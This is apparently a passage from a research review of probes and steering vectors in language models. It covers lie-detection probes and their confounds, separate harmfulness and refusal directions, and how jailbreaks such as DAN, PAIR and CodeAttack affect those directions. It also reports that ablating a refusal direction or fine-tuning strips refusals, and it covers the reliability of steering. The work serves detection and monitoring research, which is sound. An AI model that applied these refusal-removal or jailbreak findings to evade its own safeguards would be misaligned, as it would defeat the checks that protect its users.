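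The table's best evidence that the mixture matters is the contrast between its second and last rows. A version of the last row's probe restricted to the second row's topics, but with forced wrong answers, scored 0.98 on both persona tests. The other rows are harder to compare because the probes also differ in layer, fitting method and the tokens they read. Moving the first probe from the last token of the statement to the token that ends the turn raised its score from 0.63 to 0.90 with no change in the data.

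The confound a probe learns depends on the model as well as the data. The probe trained on true and false replies in the same context scored 0.03 on the compliance test in Llama, 0.99 in Gemma 3 and 0.36 in Gemma 4. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt, so at least one further confound must be involved. The new probe scored at least 0.90 on the persona tests in all three models. But nobody in these data is trying to mislead anyone, so the tests can't show whether the probe detects intent to mislead.

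### Lies and honest answers in identical words

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used cases in which a lie can't be identified from its wording. In one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Sometimes the denial is honest, and sometimes the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer. On the full dataset, checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using the activations. Some random directions reach about 0.93 for Llama, so a high score on the full dataset is weak evidence that a probe detects deception.

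They therefore compared only lies and honest answers with the same wording. For Llama, this wording was exactly "I do not know the answer." They tested two kinds of direction. Persona directions are differences of means between deceptive and honest roles. The knowledge direction contrasts 60 questions the model can answer with 60 that nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denials.

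| Model | Random directions (97.5th percentile) | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

The knowledge direction clearly beats random directions in Llama and Mistral, and narrowly in Qwen. Gemma produced only 34 lies, too few to tell whether the same holds there. The persona directions, which had ranked lies well across much of the benchmark, mostly lose their advantage when the wording is held constant. The lies and the honest denials still answer different questions, so some of the remaining signal may come from the subject matter rather than the model's knowledge.

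### Harder statements and different prompts

A probe can also fail because truth is harder to compute. Poulis and colleagues compared statements about one city with statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Truth was linearly readable in both cases, but along different directions. Probes trained on sums with one arithmetic operation also transferred poorly to sums with two or three. Tasks with more steps have longer statements, so length is a possible confound. The labels also give the correct answer rather than the model's own, so a low score may mean only that the model doesn't know the answer.

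Asking the model to judge a statement also changed the probe's direction. For simple facts, probes trained on bare statements were nearly perpendicular in many layers to probes trained on the same statements after "Is the following correct?" But adding the question improved transfer in some cases. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but averaged 0.96 with it. The question may lead the model to compute truth more uniformly.

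### One concept poorly sampled, or several concepts

Across these datasets, intent to mislead is the concept that researchers have isolated least:

| Data | Varies together with the label | Balanced or held constant |
|---|---|---|
| City statements with negations | Falsehood, disbelief | Negation |
| Instruction pairs | Instruction, possible intent | Falsehood |
| Nyoma's first dataset | Falsehood, disbelief, instruction, template, prompt length | Topic |
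| Sycophancy | Disbelief, the user's apparent error | Agreement with the user, biography |
| Expectation-inverted statements | Truth, violation of the instruction | System prompt |
| Characters, both answers after the same prompt | Falsehood, disbelief, compliance, likelihood | System prompt |
| Identical denials | Disbelief, question | Wording |

Only Natarajan and colleagues' artificial tests cover misleading answers that may contain no falsehood, such as evasions and partial truths. In those tests, the model deceives because it is prompted to.

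The evidence allows two readings. The first is that models have one general concept of truth or deception, which narrow datasets sample badly. The transfer among the five truth types supports this, as does the finding that forced wrong answers improved detection in a setting the probe had never seen. Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on a single Llama dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on all datasets except the one tested averaged 0.850.

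The second reading is that models have several concepts that researchers call by the same name. Directions that work in only one domain support this, as does the failed transfer between counting tasks. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that transfer from one set of trivia questions to another about more obscure subjects survived a reduction to 256 dimensions but disappeared at 16, so a single direction would miss most of what transfers. More variety doesn't always help. When Al Zami and colleagues built a persona direction from ten families of role-play questions, it averaged 0.881 across the benchmark, while the best single family gave 0.911.

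Holding out whole kinds of lie would help distinguish the two readings. Researchers would collect many kinds, such as sycophancy, concealment, bluffing and false denials of knowledge, and balance falsehood against compliance, likelihood, role-play and prompt length within each, so that the separation condition holds. They would then train probes on a growing number of kinds and test each probe on a kind it has never seen. The score on the unseen kind should approach that of a probe trained on it directly if there is one general concept, and level off well below that if there are several. In the three-domain example, training on the first two domains gives the weights (1, 1, 0), which perform at chance on the third, even though a probe trained on all three is perfect. The spectrum hypothesis predicts an intermediate result that depends on which kinds are held out.

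Balancing is essential because a shared confound could otherwise produce the transfer, as the fiction game may have done for Nyoma. In 2024, Junteng Liu and others found that truth probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalised much better than probes trained on a single dataset. This favours the first reading for factual correctness, but those datasets don't test different kinds of deliberate lie.

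## Harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so in most extraction data the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one. A direction computed from such data could represent harmfulness, refusal, or both. The difference matters when monitoring for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. If a jailbreak stops the refusal but the model still represents the request as harmful, a harmfulness probe would flag the request and a refusal probe would miss it.

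### Examples that break the tie

Suppose that harmfulness adds a vector a_H to the activation, refusal adds a_R, and everything else contributes c:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | c + a_H + a_R | c + a_H |
| Harmless request | c + a_R | c |

Standard datasets fill only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The difference between those cells' means is a_H + a_R, and more data of the same kind can't separate the two terms. One more cell is enough to separate them. If researchers add harmless requests that the model refuses, they can subtract the mean for answered harmless requests from the mean for refused harmless requests to get a_R, and subtract the mean for refused harmless requests from the mean for refused harmful requests to get a_H. Each comparison changes only one concept, so together they meet the separation condition. With all four cells, researchers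 can also check whether the two effects are additive.

Sorting the same examples by refusal instead of harmfulness doesn't help much to separate the two concepts. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and the model refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Sorting by harmfulness gives a_H + 0.9a_R, and sorting by refusal gives 0.9a_H + a_R. Even if a_H and a_R are perpendicular and equally long, these two vectors have a cosine of 0.994. To separate the concepts, the four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or answered need equal weight.

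The exceptions also have their own confounds. Models tend to refuse harmless requests that contain risky words, such as "How to kill a Python process", so these requests resemble harmful ones in wording. The model may also have refused because it mistook the request for a harmful one. The model's judgement of harmfulness is a separate variable from both actual harmfulness and refusal, but the usual labels record only those two.

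### One refusal direction or many

In 2024, Andy Arditi and others computed a direction by subtracting a model's mean activations on harmless requests from its mean activations on harmful ones, measured at the end of the prompt. Suppressing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore affects refusal, but it could also represent harmfulness, because the data included only harmful requests that the models refused and harmless requests that they answered.

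*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) repeated the experiment in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing the direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Refusals of benign requests stayed at 0%, but suppressing refusal was unlikely to increase them, so this result is weak evidence about side effects.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, optimised directions to control refusal, with a penalty for changing the answers to harmless requests. On TruthfulQA, suppressing the difference-of-means direction lowered the score of Gemma 2 9B from 61.1 to 52.8, while suppressing the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop was on average 40% smaller with the optimised direction. This suggests that the difference-of-means direction includes something that matters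 for truthful answers but isn't needed to control refusal.

They also found cones of directions in which every vector controlled refusal. A cone is the set of all vectors made by adding a few perpendicular basis vectors in non-negative amounts. A single refusal mechanism can produce a cone, so finding one does not show that there are several mechanisms. Suppose that harmful requests have the activation (1, 1), harmless ones have (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 1.5. Adding two units along (1, 0), (0, 1) or any direction between them makes the model refuse a harmless request. Removing any of these directions from (1, 1) leaves a sum of at most 1, so the model answers the harmful request.

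Representational independence is a stricter criterion than perpendicularity. It requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected, including in later layers. Perpendicular directions can fail to meet it because later layers may carry a change in one over to the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that do meet it. This is better evidence for separate signals, though the signals could still feed into one decision.

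One of the signals could be harmfulness. If a model refuses because it represents a request as harmful, then strengthening that representation also produces refusals, so a search that scores directions by their effect on refusal would accept the harmfulness direction too.

### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

In a chat model, a few template tokens come between the user's request and the reply. Without them, models refuse harmful requests much less often, which suggests that the decision to refuse forms at these tokens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, in models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

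At each position, they formed one cluster from the harmful requests that a model refused and another from the harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to:

| Exception | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answers | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless request that the model refuses | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

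The exceptions therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt. Among the neighbouring positions that Zhao and colleagues tried, the last token of the request was the only one where both exceptions grouped by harmfulness in every model.

The result at the end of the request is good evidence that the models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. The researchers raise another possible explanation for the result at the end of the prompt. The model may have misjudged the exceptions by then, in which case the clusters would still reflect its judgment of harmfulness.

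To settle this, they turned to steering. They took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine of only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals couldn't distinguish them. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with the instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise:

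| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the refusal direction changed the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No", which would not have happened if the direction worked by making requests seem harmful. The two directions clearly do different things. But "No" is also a word that often goes with refusing, as well as the answer for a harmless request. In an online discussion, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" they plotted for this test is the rate of answering "No", and they described the direction as eliciting words with the meaning of refusal. This effect on word choice could hide a change in the model's judgement of harm. Using "A" and "B" as the answers, with their meanings swapped in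 half of the trials, would remove the problem.

The harmfulness clusters can also be used to detect harmful requests. On persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, this detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of harmfulness, so the detector could still work after an attack that removes refusals. However, harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did, so harmfulness may not be a single concept.

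### Replications in 2026

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracted the same two directions from models in five families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20 to 28. But *HARC* computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, without selecting exceptions. In the notation above, each vector is a_H + a_R, measured at a different token. Activations at a template token could differ from those at a content word for many reasons, so a low cosine similarity doesn't by itself show that the model represents the two concepts separately.

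Successful jailbreaks supply one of the missing cells, harmful requests that the model answers. The three kinds that Chua and colleagues tested left different traces at the end of the request and the prompt:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

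The DAN result matches Zhao and colleagues' account, in which the model represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse. The PAIR result is harder to explain, because the model answered even though its "refusal" direction was active. Either the direction doesn't isolate refusal or something later in the model overrode it.

A second pair of directions came from the replies. The harmfulness direction contrasts harmful replies with benign ones, and the model answers in both cases. The refusal direction contrasts refusals with harmful replies to the same requests. These contrasts come closer to changing one concept at a time. In late layers, the two directions were nearly perpendicular. But a refusal contains no harmful instructions, so the second contrast changes the content as well as the behaviour. That may be why replies to DAN and PAIR scored high for refusal even when the model complied.

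Maskey and colleagues had data for the other missing cell, harmless requests that the model refuses. These were ordinary tasks on sensitive text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. Subtracting the activations for harmless requests that the model answered from the activations for these refused requests should give a_R, while the standard direction is a_H + a_R. At layer 17, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41. If a_H and a_R are perpendicular, that would make a_H about 2.2 times as long as a_R.

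However, the rest of their results don't fit a single a_R. The direction from answered to refused requests changed from task to task, and suppressing the standard direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than refusals of harmless ones. Steering that took the task into account eliminated the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the correct ones. Wording may be a confound, since a probe distinguished the two kinds of refusal almost perfectly from the first layer, which Maskey and colleagues attribute partly to differences in vocabulary and text sources.

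### Probes that learn the form of a request

A harmfulness probe can go wrong even when refusal isn't the problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers to separate public collections of harmful requests from ordinary instructions and questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results included these:

| Training data (harmful and harmless) | Test data | Correct |
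|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | New examples from the same collections | 99.5% |
| BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | Dolly, harmless instructions | 86.0% |
| BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | AdvBench, harmful requests | 41.7% |
| AdvBench and Alpaca | AdvBench rewritten to be harmless | 20.6% |
| AdvBench and Alpaca | The harmless rewrites, paraphrased | 96.0% |

Across seven models, the probes recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two collections they had not been trained on. When harmful requests were rewritten to keep the grammar but replace the dangerous part, as in "How to make a bread" for "How to make a bomb", the probes still classified about four in five as harmful. They stopped doing so once the rewrites were paraphrased into a different form. The probes also classified as harmful 40–80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which deliberately contain risky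 words. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored 84–100% on new examples from the probes' training collections.

These failures come from the extraction data, which had no harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones. The probe could therefore tell the two apart just as well by phrasing as by meaning. The experiments don't show that the models lack a representation of harmfulness. Wang and colleagues also probed mainly the last layer, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared token positions in the middle layers.

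A small forum study points to the same confound. In *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, Vigier wrote 20 sets of four sentences that crossed harmful and neutral content with commands and statements. Along a direction computed from phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", the effect of grammatical form (a partial η² of 0.638) was about eight times that of harmfulness (0.083). This shows that a direction named after refusal can mostly reflect grammatical form, but the result doesn't carry over to the refusal direction of Arditi and others, which is a different direction.

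Word choice can even give a probe a high score before the model has learned anything. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace studied 39 training checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 7B. Difference-of-means directions for seven categories of harm had an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even near random initialisation. On test prompts reworded by a language model, the early scores were only about 0.6–0.8, and they rose as training went on. The directions shared a common component but never merged into one, and the direction for privacy violations stayed furthest from the rest.

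### What fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse

The same confound between risky words and harm exists in the data that teach models to refuse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the replies to the harmful ones. The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B then answered:

| Reply to harmful requests in training | Harmless look-alikes (XSTest) | Harmful requests (AdvBench) | Harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) |
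|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then a reason | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the specific request | 80% | 4% | 5% |

The requests were the same in every row, so they contained the same association between risky words and harm, but the replies determined how much each model relied on it. A fixed opening is easy to predict from a keyword, while a reason that mentions counterfeiting can be predicted only from a request about counterfeiting. The polite opening did nearly as much damage as the refusal, although it expresses no refusal.

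In another test, Kim and Kim used the stock refusal only for training requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" requests that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88–90% when other words were chosen. For harmless "money" requests, the share fell from 60% to 36% when the word was "money", but it also fell to 42% when a different word was chosen. Each word had 50 test requests, so only three of the lost answers were specific to "money". These experiments measured behaviour, not directions, but they make it likely that a refusal direction would respond to different things in differently fine-tuned copies of the same model.

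### Erasing harmfulness and keeping the rest

Some safety methods try to remove harmful concepts from a model's activations completely. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* that this can be done without losing useful abilities when the representation is linear, but not in the general non-linear setting.

The earlier example of truth and formality, in which the probe (1, −1) measured truth alone, illustrates the linear case. Subtracting the probe's score times the truth direction, (1, 0), moves both the true formal text at (4, 3) and the false formal text at (2, 3) to (3, 3), which removes truth and leaves formality intact. This requires only that the unwanted concept's direction not be a weighted sum of the other concepts' directions. The subtraction doesn't remove every clue to the concept. If harmful requests are more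 often about chemistry, for example, the topic still gives some information about harmfulness.

As a non-linear example, suppose that activations lie on two circles around the origin, with harmful requests at radius 1 and harmless ones at radius 3, and that the angle encodes the topic. Projecting onto a line destroys part of the topic information and still leaves some information about the radius. The only linear projection that fully removes harmfulness also removes everything else. But a non-linear operation that moves every point to radius 2 erases harmfulness and preserves the topic. Clean erasure can therefore sometimes work for non-linearly encoded concepts, and the infeasibility result is best read as the absence of a general guarantee.

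Yang and colleagues responded by changing the training data. In their method, COCA, each example includes a short piece of reasoning that moves from identifying any unsafe concept in the request, to judging whether it is harmful, to deciding how to reply. They report that this simplifies the boundary between harmful and benign representations, so linear erasure works better. Across several intervention methods and model architectures, jailbreaks, including kinds absent from training, succeeded significantly less often, while performance on mathematics and coding remained strong.

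### A direction revealed or created

The improvement could mean that COCA exposed a harmfulness direction the model already had, or that it created a new one. The second is plausible because COCA trains the model to write its verdict before replying. Learning to predict the words of that verdict trains a linear score for harmfulness in the last layer, much as the special marker did in the pretraining experiments of Sam and colleagues. Once the model has written the verdict, a probe on later tokens may only be detecting that verdict.

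Other training can also change how these directions relate. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmful requests activated both the harmfulness and the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two rose in the trained layers and stayed higher in later layers. Attacks succeeded about 4.7 times less often than on the original models, but part of the gain probably came from ordinary refusal examples in the training data. This coupling removes some of the separation that an independent harmfulness monitor depends on, so a developer who wants such a monitor would have reason to avoid it.

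The Olmo checkpoints suggest that some structure exists before safety training. Directions from late pretraining steered the finished chat model modestly, and directions from any post-training checkpoint steered it much more effectively. But Maruyama and Pace measured steering by the rate of refusal, which they acknowledge is only a proxy for harmfulness. A pretrained model rarely refuses, so its direction would consist mostly of a_H, while a direction from a chat model that refuses harmful requests would also contain a_R. The stronger steering may come from this refusal component rather than from a clearer concept of harm.

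## Whether a steering vector is unique and changes only its concept

A vector that reliably changes refusals could be one of many that do so, and it could also change other behaviours. If several vectors have the same effect, steering with one reveals little about how the model represents the concept. Steering may also be unsafe if the vector has side effects, even when it changes refusals as intended.

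### Vectors that later layers ignore

For small α, adding αv to a middle-layer activation changes the logits by approximately αJv. The Jacobian J has a row for each token and a column for each dimension of the activation, and each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes with that coordinate. The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Since J(v + v₀) = Jv, adding such a vector to v makes no difference to the logits, to a first approximation.

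Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are not identifiable, because for any steering vector, infinitely many vectors in other directions produce the same behaviour. To illustrate their argument, suppose that activations have three coordinates and the later layers ignore the third. Then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) steer identically, although their cosine similarity is only 0.20.

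Their second argument is that an invertible linear map can change a model's coordinates, and the steering vector v with them, without changing the model's behaviour. But the transformed vector applies to the altered model and generally has a different effect in the original one. The choice of coordinates matters when researchers compare directions across models, but it doesn't give any one model several equivalent vectors.

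### A null space shared by all prompts

J depends on the prompt, so v₀ has to lie in J's null space for every prompt the vector might be used on. At the last layer, for example, normalisation rescales all activations to a standard length, so lengthening an activation doesn't change the logits. Each activation therefore lies in the null space of its own prompt's Jacobian, but generally not of another prompt's, because the other prompt's activation points in a different direction.

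Additional prompts can only shrink the shared null space. Suppose that activations have 4,096 dimensions and each prompt's Jacobian has rank 1,000, so its null space has 3,096 dimensions. If the directions that matter for one prompt are unrelated to those that matter for another, two prompts share a null space of 2,096 dimensions, four share 96, and five share none. If the same 1,000 dimensions matter for every prompt, the shared null space still has 3,096. Venkatesh and Kurapath use a single J in their proof but state their conclusion for all prompts, so they assume a shared null space without showing that one exists. The span condition can be extended to multiple prompts. To first order, a steering vector is unique if the rows of all the prompts' Jacobians together span the activation space.

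With about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, J has far more rows than columns, so even for one prompt it may have no null vector except zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect its rank to be much lower than 4,000 because output distributions have a low-dimensional structure. However, their "effective rank" leaves out directions that have weak effects, such as those below a ten-thousandth of the largest effect. Two vectors that differ only along these directions would be equivalent in practice, but researchers would have to measure the effects to show this. The paper's appendix instead estimates a null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, but later layers could be very sensitive to a direction along which activations rarely vary.

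The argument also holds only for small pushes. In the earlier ReLU example, a later layer filtered out a weak push along a direction but responded to a strong one, so a vector in the null space can still change the output at higher strength.

### Steering with random orthogonal vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested a consequence of their claim on the middle layers of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For formality, politeness and humour, they computed a difference of means v from 50 contrast pairs, such as requests for a formal and a casual message on the same topic. They then compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random vector orthogonal to it, on 100 new prompts with ten samples for each. They scored each output for the trait from 0 to 1, using word lists and simple stylistic features.

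The table shows the averages over ten random vectors. Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread, and values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible.

| Model | Trait | Cohen's d, v against v plus random vector | Correlation of scores | Random vector alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
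| Qwen2.5-3B | Humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

In the last column, steering with the random vector alone did 96–101% as well as steering with v. This is evidence against Venkatesh and Kurapath's interpretation of the small differences as confirmation. If the random vector were in the null space, using it alone would be the same as not steering, so v would have had almost no effect either. If the random vector did affect the text, it wasn't in the null space. Results in the appendix support the second possibility, since the orthogonal vector changed the logits 54–105% as much as v did.

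The trait scores may be too crude to detect v's effect. In a further test, the two vectors' formality scores differed by less than 0.023 at every steering strength tested from 0 to 2, which the paper describes as a deviation of under 2.5%. Those figures imply scores of roughly 0.9 out of 1, which leaves little room for v to raise them. A negligible difference between v and another vector is informative only if steering with v clearly works better than no steering.

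The paper also predicted that equivalent vectors would produce highly correlated scores, but the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.41. Randomness in the sampled text could explain the low correlations, so they aren't strong evidence that the vectors differ.

How Venkatesh and Kurapath built the perturbed vector is also a problem. They chose the length of the random addition so that the sum would be about as long as v. An orthogonal addition always makes the sum longer than v, so unless they also rescaled the sum, the addition must have been short. A sum 5% longer than v has a cosine of 0.95 with v, and two vectors that similar should steer alike even if there is no null space.

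It is plausible that ordinary steering vectors have many equivalents, but no one has yet proved it with a direct test. For such a test, researchers would compute the Jacobians for many prompts and find the direction that least affects the outputs across all of them. They would then add a long vector in that direction to a steering vector v with a large, well-measured effect, and try the sum on prompts of a different kind.

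If several vectors steer the model equally well, the choice among them matters little for steering but does matter for interpretation. The cosine between a "politeness vector" and a "deference vector" could depend mostly on parts of the vectors that the model never uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath list assumptions that would restore uniqueness, including independent traits, sparse vectors, consistency across layers, and data from several environments in which the spurious associations change but the trait's effect doesn't. The last assumption resembles the separation condition. Venkatesh and Kurapath leave a full test of these remedies to future work.

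### Questions that move the wrong way

A unique steering vector can still work on some inputs and fail on others. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a chat model's personality and opinions. Each question had one answer that matched a target behaviour and one that didn't. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with difference-of-means vectors at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured steerability by subtracting the other answer's logit from the matching answer's, fitting a line to that difference against steering strength, and taking the line's slope.

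In every dataset, the slope varied widely between questions and was negative for some of them, meaning that steering made the matching answer less likely for those questions. In several datasets, this happened for almost half of the questions.

The multiple-choice format helps explain why. The behaviour corresponds to answer A on some questions and B on others, but the steering vector is the same for all of them. If the Jacobian were also the same for every question, any vector would shift the balance between A and B by a fixed amount, strengthening the behaviour on half of a balanced dataset and weakening it on the other half. So steering can work here only because a vector's effect depends on the prompt.

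Suppose a vector raises the answer that matches the behaviour by c logits relative to the other answer, and also raises A by t logits relative to B on every question. The total effect is c + t when A matches the behaviour and c − t when B does. If t is greater than c, the vector makes the matching answer less likely on the half of the questions where that answer is B. Tan and colleagues found differences of this kind between A and B and between "Yes" and "No", and these differences explained much of the variation in some datasets.

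The extraction data had no such imbalance, because the researchers randomised which letter and word stood for the behaviour. Balancing removes the average difference between A and B from the vector, as it would for any confound that cancels across contrast pairs. But t also depends on how the later layers respond to the vector, which balanced pairs don't constrain.

The vectors transferred fairly well to prompts with added instructions. Across datasets, steerability with and without the change of prompt had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The two models also tended to be steerable on the same datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.77, which led Tan and colleagues to conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. A vector transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is inconvenient for safety,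 since developers would often use steering to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

### When contrast pairs agree

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the pairs that predict which datasets will be steerable. They steered layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets, using 250 pairs from each to extract the vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

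One predictor was agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the mean of these differences. Higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), gives the same information as the ratio of a typical difference's length to the length of the mean. The ratio is higher when the differences point in more varied directions, because they partly cancel in the mean. It was about two in the most steerable datasets and more than four in the least steerable. If the differences are equally long, the average cosine is the inverse of this ratio, which gives about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

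These figures suggest that vector length may explain part of the result. Braun and colleagues mostly added each vector at its natural length, and vectors from agreeing pairs are longer because less cancels out. The extra length would increase their effect even if their direction were no better. Length doesn't so easily explain why fewer questions moved the wrong way, because making a vector slightly longer shouldn't usually reverse its effect.

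The second predictor was how well the steering vector's direction separates activations with the behaviour from activations without it. Braun and colleagues measured this as the distance between the two groups' averages relative to the spread within each group. The groups were clearly separate for steerable behaviours and overlapped for the others.

In the thesis, directions fitted by classifiers separated the two groups with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that steered poorly. This is only weak evidence for another case of a concept that is readable but hard to steer, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions and then plotted those same activations. With fewer examples than dimensions, some direction will almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

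### Whether more or different pairs helped

More pairs made the vectors more stable. Braun compared vectors computed from small samples with one computed from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The samples came from the same 500 pairs, but this overlap can't explain the result, since if the differences were random, the vector from 150 of them would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.55 with the vector from all 500. Sampling noise was not the main problem, because steering still moved a third of the questions the wrong way with 250 pairs, well past the point where the vectors had settled.

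Braun and colleagues also tried seven prompt formats, which combined three elements: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and an answer already filled in. Every format gave a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. For a given behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but steering tended to work or fail on the same datasets whichever format was used.

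This could mean that quite different directions have similar effects, as the null-space argument predicts, or that each format captured a different mixture of the behaviour and its confounds. The results for single questions suggest that the vectors really do differ, because whether a vector worked on a given question often depended on the format, and the effects of some formats were negatively correlated.

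Instructions made the pairs agree much more closely. With an instruction and no answer filled in, ten pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. These vectors did not steer best, so agreement is not a reliable sign of a clean direction. The differences could agree because every pair contained the same change of instruction, which would be a shared confound. Agreement therefore helps to compare behaviours extracted with the same format, but a researcher can raise it without improving the vector.

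None of these experiments directly tests the effect of variety within a dataset. Changing the format for all pairs at once gives several vectors, each based on uniform data. To test it, researchers would need to keep the number of pairs fixed, mix formats and topics within one set, and check whether steering shifts fewer questions in the wrong direction.

### Effects on other safety behaviours

Multiple-choice logits also can't show whether steering changes behaviours it wasn't meant to change. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or be less biased. They then measured the changes on 17 datasets covering harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgement.

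They call unintended changes entanglement and calculate it as

E = √(average of (score with steering − score without steering)²),

where the average covers the datasets outside the target category. If one score rises by three points and another falls by four, E is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5. An improvement counts as much as a deterioration, so E measures how specific the steering is, not how harmful its side effects are.

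The five methods differ in how they find a direction and in what they do with it. DIM computes a difference of means and removes that direction from the activations throughout the model. Affine concept editing (ACE) also removes a direction, but sets the activation to a reference level along it. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds a difference of means from multiple-choice pairs. PCA adds a main axis of variation, and Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) adds directions at a series of layers. The table gives the gain on the target divided by entanglement:

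| Target | Model | ACE | DIM | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Gemma | 5.96 | – | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Harmful compliance | Llama | 7.72 | 6.50 | 0.87 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| Harmful compliance | Qwen | 9.40 | 4.48 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
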